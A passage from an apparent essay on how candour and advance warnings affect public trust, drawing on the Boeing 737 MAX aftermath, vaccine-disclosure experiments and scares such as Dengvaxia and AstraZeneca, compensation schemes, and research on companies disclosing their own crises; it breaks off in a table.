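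The agreement was two days from expiring in January 2024 when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper fraud-prevention programme. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute at all. In return, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, which Fortune (2025) reports would cover fines, compensation for the families and safety improvements.

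O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he thought he had no authority to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Insurance Journal reports. Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit rejected their petitions on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), holding that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that the court could not review the dismissal itself. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the court had called an earlier challenge premature and now said this one came too late. The court refused in May to reconsider, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

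The civil cases have gone better for the families. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish-born United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) identifies him as Mick Ryan and reports that Boeing admitted full responsibility in court. His widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had led the appeal in the criminal case. In September, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported that payments from a $444.5 million fund for the estates of all 346 victims were about to start.

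### Passengers' willingness to fly

Surveys during the grounding suggested that many travellers would avoid the MAX. In May 2019, Barclays found that 44% of the air passengers it surveyed would wait at least a year after the plane's return before flying on it. In December 2019, 40% of regular flyers told Boeing's researchers that they were unwilling to fly on it at all.

Airlines that resumed MAX flights offered to rebook nervous passengers but reported little sign of people avoiding the plane. These reports are hard to compare with the surveys because the pandemic had emptied most flights, and the few remaining passengers may have been unusually unconcerned about risk. It is also much easier to reject a plane in a survey than to give up a cheap direct flight, and many people never check which model they will fly on.

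But the worry had not disappeared. After the panel blew out in January 2024, the travel search site Kayak reported that use of its filter for excluding MAX planes had increased about 15-fold. Only a small minority of travellers may have used the filter, and Kayak counted searches rather than bookings. Airlines kept buying the plane. Ryanair, Europe's largest airline by passenger numbers, had ordered up to 300 more in 2023.

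## How candour affects trust and acceptance: vaccines

Airlines could keep filling the 737 MAX while many people said they distrusted it, but a vaccination programme needs people to consent knowingly, often more than once and for their children. If an authority mentions a side effect, some people may decide against the vaccine. If it does not mention the side effect and people find out later, they may refuse the next vaccine too.

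Suppose that disclosing a rare side effect makes 2 in every 100 people refuse a vaccine but, if there is a safety scare later, keeps 10 in 100 from refusing the next vaccine. On average, disclosure then prevents more refusals than it causes if the chance of a scare is above 20%. An official who is confident in the vaccine will think the chance is far lower, and may expect to have left the job before a scare happens. The official therefore has a motive to stay vague, leaving aside the requirement of informed consent.

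The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers have often measured how many people a disclosure puts off, but rarely how much it helps after a scare.

### Experiments before anyone is harmed

Petersen and colleagues found that candour about a vaccine's drawbacks lowered acceptance but raised trust. They also tested whether an authority could avoid the loss of acceptance by being vague. Some participants read specific facts in favour of an imaginary Covid-19 vaccine, some read specific facts against it, and others read vague reassurance. According to *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, the unfavourable facts included that the vaccine was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine, while the vague version called it "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

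Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to have the vaccine, and it left them less trusting of the health authorities and more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, disclosing unfavourable facts reduced willingness only slightly more than vague reassurance did. Staying vague would therefore do very little to protect uptake.

Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* also quotes Michael Bang Petersen as arguing that people who hesitate because of a disclosed drawback have a reason to hesitate. The authorities can still discuss that reason with them and explain why the vaccine may be worth having. Someone who suspects a cover-up is presumably harder to win over, though the experiments did not test whether either group could be persuaded later.

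Kerr, Freeman and colleagues point out in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* (2021) that an early version of the Danish and American study lacked a control group, so it could rank the messages but not show which of them had changed anyone's mind.

Their own Cambridge experiments did include such a group. In January 2021 they divided 2,097 British adults into five groups. One read a table of results from the trial of Moderna's vaccine, with the company's name removed. It showed that 90.1% of people given the vaccine reported pain where the needle went in, compared with 18.8% of those given a placebo. Other groups read questions and answers about the same trial, an account of how regulators had approved the vaccines so quickly, or an explanation of how the vaccines work. None of this material significantly changed how effective people thought the vaccines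 were, how much they worried about side effects or whether they intended to have one.

A second experiment, with 2,217 people, added caveats about effectiveness and reminders to keep up precautions such as social distancing. These additions again had no overall effect on intentions, and some of the franker messages made people think the vaccines were more effective.

The two sets of results are compatible. The Cambridge participants read about a vaccine that worked extremely well but often caused a sore arm, while the unfavourable descriptions in the other study presented a vaccine as worse than a familiar one. People may simply have been reacting to how good the vaccine was. If so, a developer has less to fear from disclosing a modest drawback than a serious one.

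Candour may also increase trust most among people who are already doubtful, the group most likely to lead a backlash. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises a trial in which British adults read either a message persuading them to have a Covid-19 vaccine or a balanced account of the evidence. Readers overall found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted it slightly more. A second study, about nuclear power, had similar results. The Communication Initiative quotes the researchers' warning that people who try to maximise their influence may lose the trust of some of the audience, especially those who already disagreed with them.

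*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% of them said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61% said that important information had been missing. But people who have already decided against a vaccine may blame the authorities' communication for a decision they would have made anyway.

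None of these studies tested whether the trust that candour earns survives the news that a vaccine has injured someone.

### An unexpected side effect in Japan

Some people who had a Covid-19 vaccine, most often Moderna's, developed a red, itchy swelling on the arm about a week later, which doctors called "COVID arm". It was unpleasant but seldom serious. Three economists used it to study how a side effect changes people's opinions.

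In *Updated beliefs and shaken confidence*, Fukai, Kawata and Nakabayashi (2023) surveyed 15,000 Japanese adults in February 2021, before the public could get the vaccines, and surveyed 9,668 of them again in March 2022. They compared vaccinated people who reported COVID arm with similar vaccinated people who did not, adjusting for differences such as age, sex, and initial confidence in vaccines. The analysis included 8,291 people.

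The COVID arm lowered the share of people who thought vaccination was safe by 4.3 percentage points, from a starting level of 68% among those who later had the reaction. It lowered the share who had a second dose by 1.5 percentage points. It did not significantly affect confidence in the regulator, confidence in science or the belief that vaccination is important.

Fukai and colleagues suggest that people had already allowed for surprises with a new vaccine when they placed their trust in the regulator and in science. If so, a general awareness that things can go wrong may protect trust in institutions even when nobody has mentioned the particular problem. But the vaccine reaction was mild, and almost everyone who had it still came back for a second dose, so trust in the regulator may not have been at much risk.

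The study cannot show whether a warning would have helped, because it did not compare people who had heard about COVID arm beforehand with people who had not. Confidence might have fallen by only one point among people who were warned, or by the same 4.3 points, because a swollen arm is unpleasant even when you expect it. A warning might also have put some people off the first dose, so the comparison would have left them out. The study treats the reaction as a surprise to everyone, but Japanese newspapers were writing about "Moderna arm" by the summer of 2021, so some people probably expected it.

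### Preparing people for bad news

Stedtnitz and colleagues came closer to a direct test. On 22 December 2020 they asked 2,165 people in Britain to imagine being offered a Covid-19 vaccine. Some read that the vaccine was 90% effective, and others read that 2 in 10,000 people would develop serious side effects, most commonly Bell's palsy, which paralyses the muscles on one side of the face. Within each group, a third saw only that figure. Another third also saw a range (83% to 97% effective, or 1 to 6 serious side effects per 10,000), and the rest saw the range with an explanation of why nobody could be more exact.

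After some unrelated questions, everyone who had seen figures received one of two pieces of bad news from the manufacturer: the vaccine was 83% effective, or it caused serious side effects in 6 out of 10,000 people. Each figure was at the worst end of the range that some participants had already seen.

| What people had seen first | Found the new effectiveness figure about as expected | Found the new side-effect figure about as expected |
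|---|---|---|
| A single figure | 11% | 36% |
| A range | 30% | 46% |
| A range and an explanation | 32% | 48% |

The ranges therefore made the bad news less surprising, which is how a warning is supposed to reduce signal value. They also helped slightly to preserve people's willingness to have the vaccine. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were 0.2 to 0.3 points more willing on a seven-point scale than those who had seen a single figure. After the bad news about side effects, the difference was about 0.2 points and not quite statistically significant. People who had seen a range did not think the vaccine was any safer than the others did.

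The weaker result for side effects is the most relevant here because side effects, like accidents, can injure people. Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that people may respond to risks of injury more with feeling than with analysis. They also note that people may have seen little difference between 2 in 10,000 and 6 in 10,000, in which case a warning had little backlash to prevent.

At first, adding a range did not reduce people's willingness to have the vaccine, although those who also read the explanation, which mentioned that side effects might appear later, rated it very slightly less safe.

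Compared with the 538 people in the study who read no figures, people who read the single side-effect figure were 0.67 points less willing to have the vaccine, and those who read the range were 0.51 points less willing. These losses are two to three times as large as any loss the range later prevented. On these results, an authority that is going to publish a side-effect rate anyway should add the range, but one that could say nothing has a reason to stay silent. We don't know whether silence would still have been better after the bad news, because the analysis of that stage leaves out the people who had read no figures.

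The participants were also fairly forgiving. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked 581 people why the manufacturer's side-effect figure had risen. About 77% thought the first figure had been its best guess at the time, and only 8% thought it had exaggerated to sell more vaccines. People may be less forgiving of real manufacturers, particularly if a journalist finds emails suggesting that the company knew the risk was higher.

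*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) reports a different experiment, which tested the effect of warning people that official advice would change. The researchers showed 1,399 Americans short reminders of what public health authorities had said about Covid-19. For half, the reminders stressed changes, such as the authorities advising against masks and later recommending them. For the other half, the advice in the reminders had stayed the same. Some people in each half first read a 98-word message explaining that science improves as evidence accumulates, so good advice has to change as well. Everyone then rated how trustworthy the authorities were, from one to seven.

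| | Advice had stayed the same | Advice had changed |
|---|---|---|
| No forewarning | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Forewarning | 4.98 | 5.08 |

Being reminded of changes lowered trust among people who had not been forewarned, but made no significant difference among those who had. Ratings of the authorities' expertise and people's intentions to get vaccinated followed the same pattern.

However, the forewarning seems to have done some harm when the advice did not change. People who read it and then saw consistent advice rated the authorities as less expert than people who had read no forewarning (5.01 against 5.30), and reported taking fewer precautions against Covid-19. A developer's warning might do similar harm when the accident never happens, as is the case with most warnings.

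An authority that gave the warning itself would probably see a smaller effect. People read the message moments before the reminders, and it came from researchers with nothing to excuse. Gretton and colleagues acknowledge that the public might dismiss the same words as an excuse if they came from the officials who later changed the advice. The message also gave people a favourable way to interpret the change, as well as warning them about it. This resembles inoculation, in which people hear a weak form of a criticism together with an answer to it. A change in advice about masks is also very different from a child being hospitalised.

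### What people had heard before four vaccine scares

Real scares involve actual injuries, but they differ in much more than what the authorities had said.

| Programme | What people had heard beforehand | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Severe reactions are possible with any vaccine | Rare cases of paralysis | The government ended the programme, and thousands of people claimed damages |
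| Dengvaxia, Philippines, 2016–17 | Officials said it was safe, while some experts publicly disagreed | A higher risk of severe dengue for some children | Confidence in all vaccines collapsed |
| Flu vaccine for young children, Australia, 2010 | No warning that convulsions would be unusually common | Convulsions after one brand | Parents became wary of flu vaccines but mostly trusted others |
| AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, Europe, 2021 | No specific warning of clots, which the trials were too small to detect | Rare blood clots | Trust fell slightly, and many people preferred other brands |

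In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and more than 40 million people had the vaccine between October and December. No pandemic followed, and the government stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis from which most people recover but some die. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated.

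People had signed a consent form before their injection. It listed sore arms, fever and aches, and added that any vaccine or drug could cause severe or even fatal reactions, but it did not mention Guillain-Barré syndrome. This weak, general warning did little to protect anyone. More than 4,000 people filed claims against the government, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which had championed the programme, lost his job.

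It would have been more useful for officials to warn that, among millions of elderly people vaccinated, some would die within days by chance. In October 1976 three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after having the vaccine, and several states suspended their programmes even though investigators found no link. Officials could have estimated the number of chance deaths before the first clinic opened, and people who had heard the estimate would have had less reason to be alarmed by three deaths.

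The swine flu programme is still a poor guide to the effect of warnings, because many people would have thought it a mistake even without the paralysis. The government had vaccinated a fifth of the country against a disease that did not spread.

### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

The Dengvaxia scare did far more damage. In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving schoolchildren a new vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne virus, in the regions with the most cases. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in children who had never had the disease. The government suspended the programme the next month and banned the vaccine in February 2019.

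Over 830,000 children had received at least one dose by the time of the suspension, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*. An estimated 80% to 85% of the children in the programme had already had dengue. The vaccine gave them only partial protection, so some were still bound to catch dengue. The remaining 15% to 20%, perhaps 125,000 to 165,000 children, were at greater risk. The public and the news media widely blamed the vaccine for all the dengue cases in both groups, and parents could not tell which group their child belonged to.

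The concern predated Sanofi's announcement. An earlier trial had found more hospital cases among vaccinated children in the youngest age group, so regulators had approved the vaccine only for those aged nine and over. The American dengue specialist Scott Halstead had argued that the danger depended on whether a child had already been infected, and the Filipino doctors Antonio and Leonila Dans had urged the health department to wait. In July 2016 the World Health Organization said the vaccine might, in theory, increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never been infected.

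Few parents are likely to have read the experts' warnings. The Inquirer's *What's at stake with the dengue vaccine*, a newspaper column, described parents as having been assured that the vaccines were safe and now hearing that they were dangerous. Parents therefore reacted as people who had heard only reassurance, while the warnings gave prosecutors and politicians evidence that the government should have known of the danger. The Justice Department later moved to prosecute Sanofi officials and the former health secretary. This combination of an unwarned public and documented expert warnings is especially bad for the people in charge, and it resembles what happened to TEPCO after its tsunami calculation came out.

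Researchers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) surveyed Filipinos' confidence in vaccines in 2015 and again, with 1,500 people, in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% to 21%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are effective fell from 82% to 22%. The questions were about vaccines in general, so one vaccine had damaged the reputation of all of them. Vaccination rates also fell, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed.

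Politics made this collapse much worse, so it can't be attributed to the earlier reassurance alone. The government that had launched the programme lost power a few months later, and its successor had strong reasons to investigate. Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 people who had worked on vaccine policy in the Philippines for *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*, and one of them called the affair a "political circus". A blogger's viral post accused the authorities of genocide against Filipino children. The Public Attorney's Office investigated one child's death with a televised autopsy, although other sources said the child had already been ill.

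The interviews also show how blame spread to people who had made none of the decisions. Parents were angry with teachers because the children had been vaccinated at school. Education department officials thought the health department had let this happen. Health officials who might have answered parents' questions often could not speak publicly because of the legal investigations. A government that expects prosecution after an accident may therefore lose the chance to explain itself when people most want to hear from it.

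*The importance of effective risk communication and transparency* (Dayrit, Mendoza and Valenzuela) recommends better communication about risks and more openness about how the government makes decisions. LSHTM likewise urged health authorities to build trust continuously instead of waiting for the next pandemic. This advice is sensible, but the controversy can't show how much difference following it would have made.

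A specific warning in 2016 might have put fewer children at risk, which matters more than softening the backlash. If parents had known that the danger depended on a previous infection, they could have asked for a blood test first or decided to wait. The World Health Organization later recommended testing people before vaccination. Testing from the start would have made the programme slower, more expensive and probably smaller.

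*Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a 2025 study of Philippine television, notes that confidence in vaccines seemed to be recovering by 2020. A presentation summarised in *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* (2025) argued that the scare still reduced the uptake of Covid-19 vaccines in the Philippines, Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam. Malaysians had not heard the Philippine government's reassurances, so if this is right, the scare spread to people whose own authorities had not misled them.

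### The suspensions in Australia and Europe

In March 2010 Australian doctors began reporting unusual numbers of young children with fevers and convulsions after a flu vaccine. On 23 April the country's chief medical officer suspended flu vaccination for all children under five. Investigators eventually linked 99 cases of convulsions to the vaccine and traced the problem to one brand, made by bioCSL. Children could have the other brands again from 30 July.

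King and Leask (2017), in *The impact of a vaccine scare on parental views*, interviewed 25 parents in Sydney over the following year. Most remembered that something bad had happened, but they were unsure which vaccine was involved and whether children had died. Sixteen of the interviews took place after the other brands became available again, but no parent mentioned knowing this. The authorities had acted quickly to stop the harm but had not managed to tell these parents about the outcome.

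Yet almost all the parents still trusted the other childhood vaccines. They had received those vaccines as children and thought of them as tried and tested, whereas the flu vaccine changed every year. One parent found the suspension reassuring because it showed the safety system worked. The exception was a mother who became nervous about every vaccine and connected the episode with the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

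Familiarity seems to have limited the damage in Sydney, although the Australian interviews involved only a few people, all from three childcare centres. Familiarity can't be enough on its own, because Filipinos knew the measles vaccine just as well, and in 2015 their country was among the ten most confident in vaccines. In Australia, however, no one had politicised the scare, the injuries were visible within hours of the injection, and the authorities themselves had stopped the vaccinations.

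One mother said the news made her hesitate because she now knew about the risk and would blame herself if she went ahead and something happened to her child. Warnings can evidently shift responsibility to parents in their own minds as well as in other people's. This may protect the authority from blame, but parents can avoid the guilt by refusing the vaccine, at least if they feel less responsible for a disease than for an injection. A warning could therefore reduce both blame of the authority and vaccine uptake by making parents feel responsible.

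In March 2021 the Netherlands and many other European countries paused the use of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine because a few people had developed unusual blood clots. *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys conducted just before the Dutch pause and just after vaccinations resumed, with 2,628 respondents. Trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Intentions to get a Covid-19 vaccine did not change significantly.

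However, respondents were much less willing to have AstraZeneca's vaccine than Covid-19 vaccines in general, by 0.7 points. The clots were probably one reason, but this is a comparison between brands, and some people may already have preferred the vaccines with better trial results. As with the Australian parents, much of the doubt was about one particular vaccine. Unlike Filipino parents in 2017, people could usually choose a different vaccine.

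*Information and vaccine hesitancy* used survey responses from over 35,000 people in 28 European countries, 17 of which suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. Hesitancy had been growing since the start of the vaccination campaign, and the controversy added relatively little to it. Trust in the relevant institutions was also gradually declining. Someone who looked only at the weeks around the suspensions could easily have blamed them for changes that had already begun.

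De Vries and colleagues conclude that governments should tell people about the possibility of very rare, severe side effects before introducing a new vaccine. Their surveys don't test this, since they did not compare people who had heard such a warning with people who had not. The authorities also could not have warned of the specific side effect in advance, because a trial of 20,000 people would probably miss one that affects perhaps one person in 50,000.

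Once the clots came to light, British officials gave a specific warning. On 7 April 2021 they published charts, prepared by the Cambridge centre where Kerr and Freeman worked, that compared the vaccine's clot risk with its benefits at each age. For people in their twenties who were unlikely to catch Covid-19, the vaccine was expected to cause about 1.1 serious clots per 100,000 people and prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care. For older people, the benefits were far greater than the risk. The government therefore offered adults under 30 a different vaccine. People could see why the advice had changed, and younger adults could avoid the risk and still be vaccinated.

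### Compensation for vaccine injuries

Compensation might reduce blame in a way that a warning can't. An injured person who sues must usually prove that somebody was at fault or that the product was defective. A no-fault scheme pays people who can show that a vaccine probably injured them, so they don't need to accuse anyone of carelessness. Setting up such a scheme also means admitting in advance that some people will be injured, so it is a kind of warning too.

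The United States ended up with such an arrangement in 1976 without planning it. Insurers refused to cover the makers of the swine flu vaccine, so Congress made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit. In 1978 the government decided that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome would not have to prove negligence, only that the vaccine had caused their illness. Many still spent years in court arguing about the cause. The insurers' refusal had also been bad publicity. They mainly feared the cost of lawsuits, but people could naturally have concluded that they thought the vaccine was dangerous.

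Britain introduced payments for severe vaccine injuries in 1979, after reports that the whooping cough vaccine could cause brain damage and a campaign by parents who believed it had injured their children. King and Leask note that vaccination rates had fallen from 80% to 30%, and that more than 300,000 people caught the disease and 70 died. Vaccination rates took most of the 1980s to recover, so the scheme did not restore confidence quickly, though it might have done more if it had existed before the scare.

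Congress created the American compensation scheme for childhood vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A small tax on each dose funds the scheme, which has paid out more than $5 billion. Injured people must apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer. The 1986 law also requires doctors to give families written information about each vaccine's risks, so Congress evidently saw warning and compensation as complements. The scheme has made lawsuits against manufacturers much rarer, but this is weak evidence that people blame the manufacturers less, because the law also restricts their right to sue. Some critics of vaccines treat that restriction as proof that the companies have something to hide.

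A compensation scheme that pays too little can itself cause resentment. Britain pays a fixed £120,000, and only to people assessed as at least 60% disabled. Families of people who died or were badly injured after AstraZeneca's vaccine complained that this was inadequate and sued the company. In the Philippines, the health department gave children who had received Dengvaxia priority treatment in government hospitals and free medicines. Officials told Reñosa and colleagues that this took money from other child health programmes, and the benefits did not prevent the loss of confidence.

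No experiment appears to have tested whether people blame a manufacturer or government less when a scheme already exists to compensate the injured. Researchers could easily test this by adding a sentence about compensation to stories like those Laughery's students read. It would be worth varying when the compensation is offered, because a fund set up before any injury looks prudent, while an offer made afterwards can look like an attempt to buy silence.

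### Uncertainty that the evidence does not support

An authority does not always gain trust by admitting more doubt, as recent events in the United States show. Until November 2025, the CDC's web page on vaccines and autism said that vaccines do not cause autism, which many large studies support. The CDC then changed the page to say that this claim was not based on evidence because studies had not ruled out a link.

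The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an international study, using American data, of the CDC's switch that year to uncertainty-based wording. It reports that even subtle changes in language can significantly affect how people see vaccines and the authorities. LISAvienna, a life-science organisation in Vienna, reports that the message reduced participants' trust in the CDC and increased their support for habits of thought typical of science denial, such as quoting studies selectively and demanding impossible standards of proof.

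The messages in the earlier experiments gave people definite information, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict those experiments, where ranges barely reduced trust and disclosed drawbacks increased it. A range of 1 to 6 cases per 10,000 gives a likely upper limit on the risk, unlike a statement that nobody has ruled out a link. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite earlier reviews showing that people react worse to uncertainty expressed in words than in numbers, and worst of all when it comes from disagreement among experts. A page that reverses what the same agency said a month earlier combines both problems.

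People's politics and their opinion of the source may also matter. Ihlen, Fladmoe and Steen-Johnsen designed a Norwegian experiment to examine both factors. Their paper, *Uncertainty Communication in a High-Trust Society* (2024), describes the research on uncertainty and trust as mixed. The CDC's leadership changed with the government in 2025, so some Americans will have read the new wording as a political statement, whatever it said about the evidence.

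The 2026 study recommends that authorities openly document significant changes to their messages, keep them in line with the evidence and, where possible, test them on the public first. A warning that overstates the danger can presumably mislead people as badly as reassurance that understates it, and a parent who skips a measles vaccine because of such a warning has been harmed by it.

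## Reporting one's own failure first: company crises and data breaches

Sanofi Pasteur revealed Dengvaxia's danger itself, and the announcement set off the scare in the Philippines. The reaction might have been worse if a journalist had found the same analysis in a leaked file. Researchers have tested many times whether it matters who reveals a failure, usually with two versions of a story, one in which the company admits it and one in which somebody else reveals it.

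The experiments vary only who breaks the bad news, which comes out either way. A real company can hope that nobody will ever find out, and the experiments can't show whether confessing works out better for it than successfully keeping the secret. They also involve less foreknowledge than an advance warning does, since a company that reports a leak may have discovered it only the day before.

### Why breaking the news first might help

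Trial lawyers used this tactic before companies did. A defence lawyer who expects the prosecutor to bring up damaging evidence mentions it first. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that this led mock jurors to see the evidence as less damaging, even when the lawyer did not play it down.

*Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) suggests two reasons why reporting a failure first might also work for companies. People expect a company to protect its own interests, so one that volunteers damaging information seems unusually honest. And when an outsider reveals the information, people may suspect that the company was hiding it and conclude that it must be serious.

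Self-disclosure may also make the story less interesting. Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016) found in *Is old news no news?* that after an organisation had disclosed its own crisis, people paid less attention to later bad publicity, and the publicity did less harm to its reputation.

The evidence that disclosing its own crisis makes a company more credible is stronger than the evidence that it makes the crisis seem less serious. In an early experiment on company crises, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) compared a company that disclosed its crisis first with one that let somebody else do so. People rated the first company as more credible and its crisis as less severe. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, also found that self-disclosure could help, but found no effect on how severe the crisis seemed.

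Some of these advantages should apply to warnings too. A carmaker that tells buyers about glare is also speaking against its own interest, and nobody can later accuse it of hiding the problem. But a warning may not make the accident less newsworthy. Reporters might lose interest in a known fault, or they might focus on the fact that the company knew about it.

### Experiments on self-disclosure

Fennis and Stroebe ran three experiments with Dutch students. In the first, 65 students read a newspaper article about an invented drug company whose cholesterol drug caused headaches. In one version the company had announced this at a press conference, and in the other an outside agency had discovered it. The students could then order the company's free CD-ROM, which would check their health. Of those who read that the company had come forward, 59% ordered it, compared with 13% of the others.

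This is a very large effect on actual behavior, although ordering a free disc is much less risky than taking the drug. The experiment had no group that read nothing about headaches, so it doesn't show how many orders the company lost because of the bad news in either version.

The second experiment, with 71 students, involved a real chemicals manufacturer that had supposedly spilled waste into the Rhine. Either the company or an environmental group broke the news. Students also saw older headlines that presented the company as either successful or troubled. For the troubled company, average trustworthiness on a five-point scale was 2.83 if it had reported the spill itself and 2.31 if the environmental group had. For the successful company, the two figures were almost identical, at 2.77 and 2.78.

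In the third experiment, 74 students read about an insurer that had wrongly rejected customers' claims. Self-disclosure again helped only an insurer with a bad reputation, and an insurer with a good reputation still fared much better.

In one of the later, larger studies, Alriyami's *Steal Thunder or Be Trumped Up* (2020), 940 American Twitter users read tweets about invented crises at Dow, Cadillac, Nestlé and Southwest Airlines. The tweets came from either the company or *The New York Times*. People found the company more credible, and were more willing to buy from it, when it had tweeted the news itself.

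*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments on what a confession should contain, with 1,573 students, mostly in Canada. The wrongdoer was always a man, either a politician whose team had taken money from a banned donor or a doctor who had neglected a patient after surgery. In the main experiment, 201 students rated the politician's trustworthiness from one to nine.

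| How the students learned about the donation | Average trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| An oversight committee revealed it | 3.76 |
| Brian revealed it | 4.75 |
| Brian revealed it and explained why he was coming forward | 5.63 |
| Brian revealed it and explained how his team had found the problem | 5.73 |

Explaining the confession therefore helped about as much as confessing. Giving both explanations was no better than giving one. Across all six experiments combined, including some that found no significant benefit on their own, the explanations made Brian seem slightly more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert. The lack of effect on expertise matters for a company whose customers doubt its competence more than its honesty.

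These findings are useful to companies because a company can say immediately how it found a problem and why it is telling people, even though investigators often don't know the cause for weeks. Emotional tone may matter too. In *Implications of stealing thunder*, an experiment with 168 people, organisations that disclosed their own crisis recovered their reputation better if they expressed sadness than if they stuck to the facts. Expressing sadness made no difference when the organisation let others break the news.

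### Which companies and which failures

Researchers disagree about which companies gain most from self-disclosure. Ardion Beldad and colleagues at the University of Twente presented 273 Dutch people with a company crisis for *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018). When companies disclosed the crisis themselves, people trusted those with a good reputation more than those with a bad one. This result seems to contradict Fennis and Stroebe, but they measured how much each type of company gained by speaking first, and a reputable company may end up with more trust however the news comes out.

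Lee's results are harder to reconcile with theirs. People strongly attached to a brand reacted more favourably to its self-disclosure than people who were not. Perhaps attachment makes people want to credit a company for its honesty, whereas reading a few good headlines about an unfamiliar company does not.

The Twente researchers' results also conflict. Beldad and colleagues found that self-disclosure worked better than waiting when a product had harmed people. Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink (2018), in *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type*, presented 180 Dutch people with similar types of crises and found no advantage when a product had caused the harm. Self-disclosure protected trust only when the company had behaved immorally.

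With 180 people divided among four groups, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Fennis and Stroebe's students also responded very well to the company that disclosed its drug's side effect. Self-disclosure therefore probably helps after product failures, but the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the story. None of these stories involved hundreds of deaths. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises and concluded that the tactic may not work equally well in every culture.

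### When people notice the motive

Dolnik and colleagues found that the courtroom tactic stopped working if the opposing lawyer told jurors it had been used on them. Lee found that the benefit also disappeared in company crises when people knew the company was trying to persuade them.

This makes sense if self-disclosure works by making the company look honest. People give a company credit for acting against its own interest, and withdraw that credit once they realise the confession serves its interest. The tactic may therefore become less effective as more public relations firms recommend it.

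Some people are suspicious of self-disclosure without any prompting. Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, asked 286 Koreans what they thought of companies that disclose their own crises. Some called the disclosure selfish and irresponsible because they distrusted all companies. In a follow-up experiment with 426 people, self-disclosure improved judgements of the company's ethics, but Kim and Lee concluded that a company also has to take good follow-up action to be believed.

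The Cardiff results can be reconciled with this. Brian gained trust by drawing attention to his motives, but he said that he did not want to betray the public's trust and that dishonesty was wrong, and the students had no reason to doubt him. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that some explanations would backfire, such as admitting that an employee had threatened to go to the press. They also cite Krylova and colleagues, who found that people who confess seem more credible when they would probably have got away with it.

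A warning has an advantage here because a company that issues one years before an accident can't be trying to preempt a particular news story. People can still suspect other motives, such as avoiding lawsuits or, with AI companies, making the product sound powerful.

### Inoculation before a crisis

In most self-disclosure experiments, people hear from the company only after the failure. Inoculation experiments come closer to testing an advance warning because people hear a weakened criticism and a rebuttal before they hear the bad news.

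Hua-Hsin Wan and Michael Pfau applied this idea to company crises in 2004. *Countering accusations with inoculation* (Einwiller and Johar, 2013) reports that their pre-crisis messages protected the company among people who already liked it, but had no effect on people who were neutral or hostile. This is a problem for anyone hoping that warnings will win over a technology's opponents. In the same study, purely positive messages also protected the company, and seemed to be the better choice if no crisis followed.

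Einwiller and Johar thought the right message might also work on people hostile to a company. They tested this with a real electronics discounter that consumer advocates had accused of advertising bargains without keeping enough in stock. Some members of an online consumer panel saw an advertisement in which the company acknowledged this criticism before explaining how it planned its stock. Others saw the same explanation without the acknowledgement, and a third group saw no advertisement. Ten days later, everyone read a newspaper article containing the accusation.

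The analysis covered 136 people who either identified strongly with the company or felt very distant from it.

| Seven-point scales | No message | Positive message | Message acknowledging the criticism |
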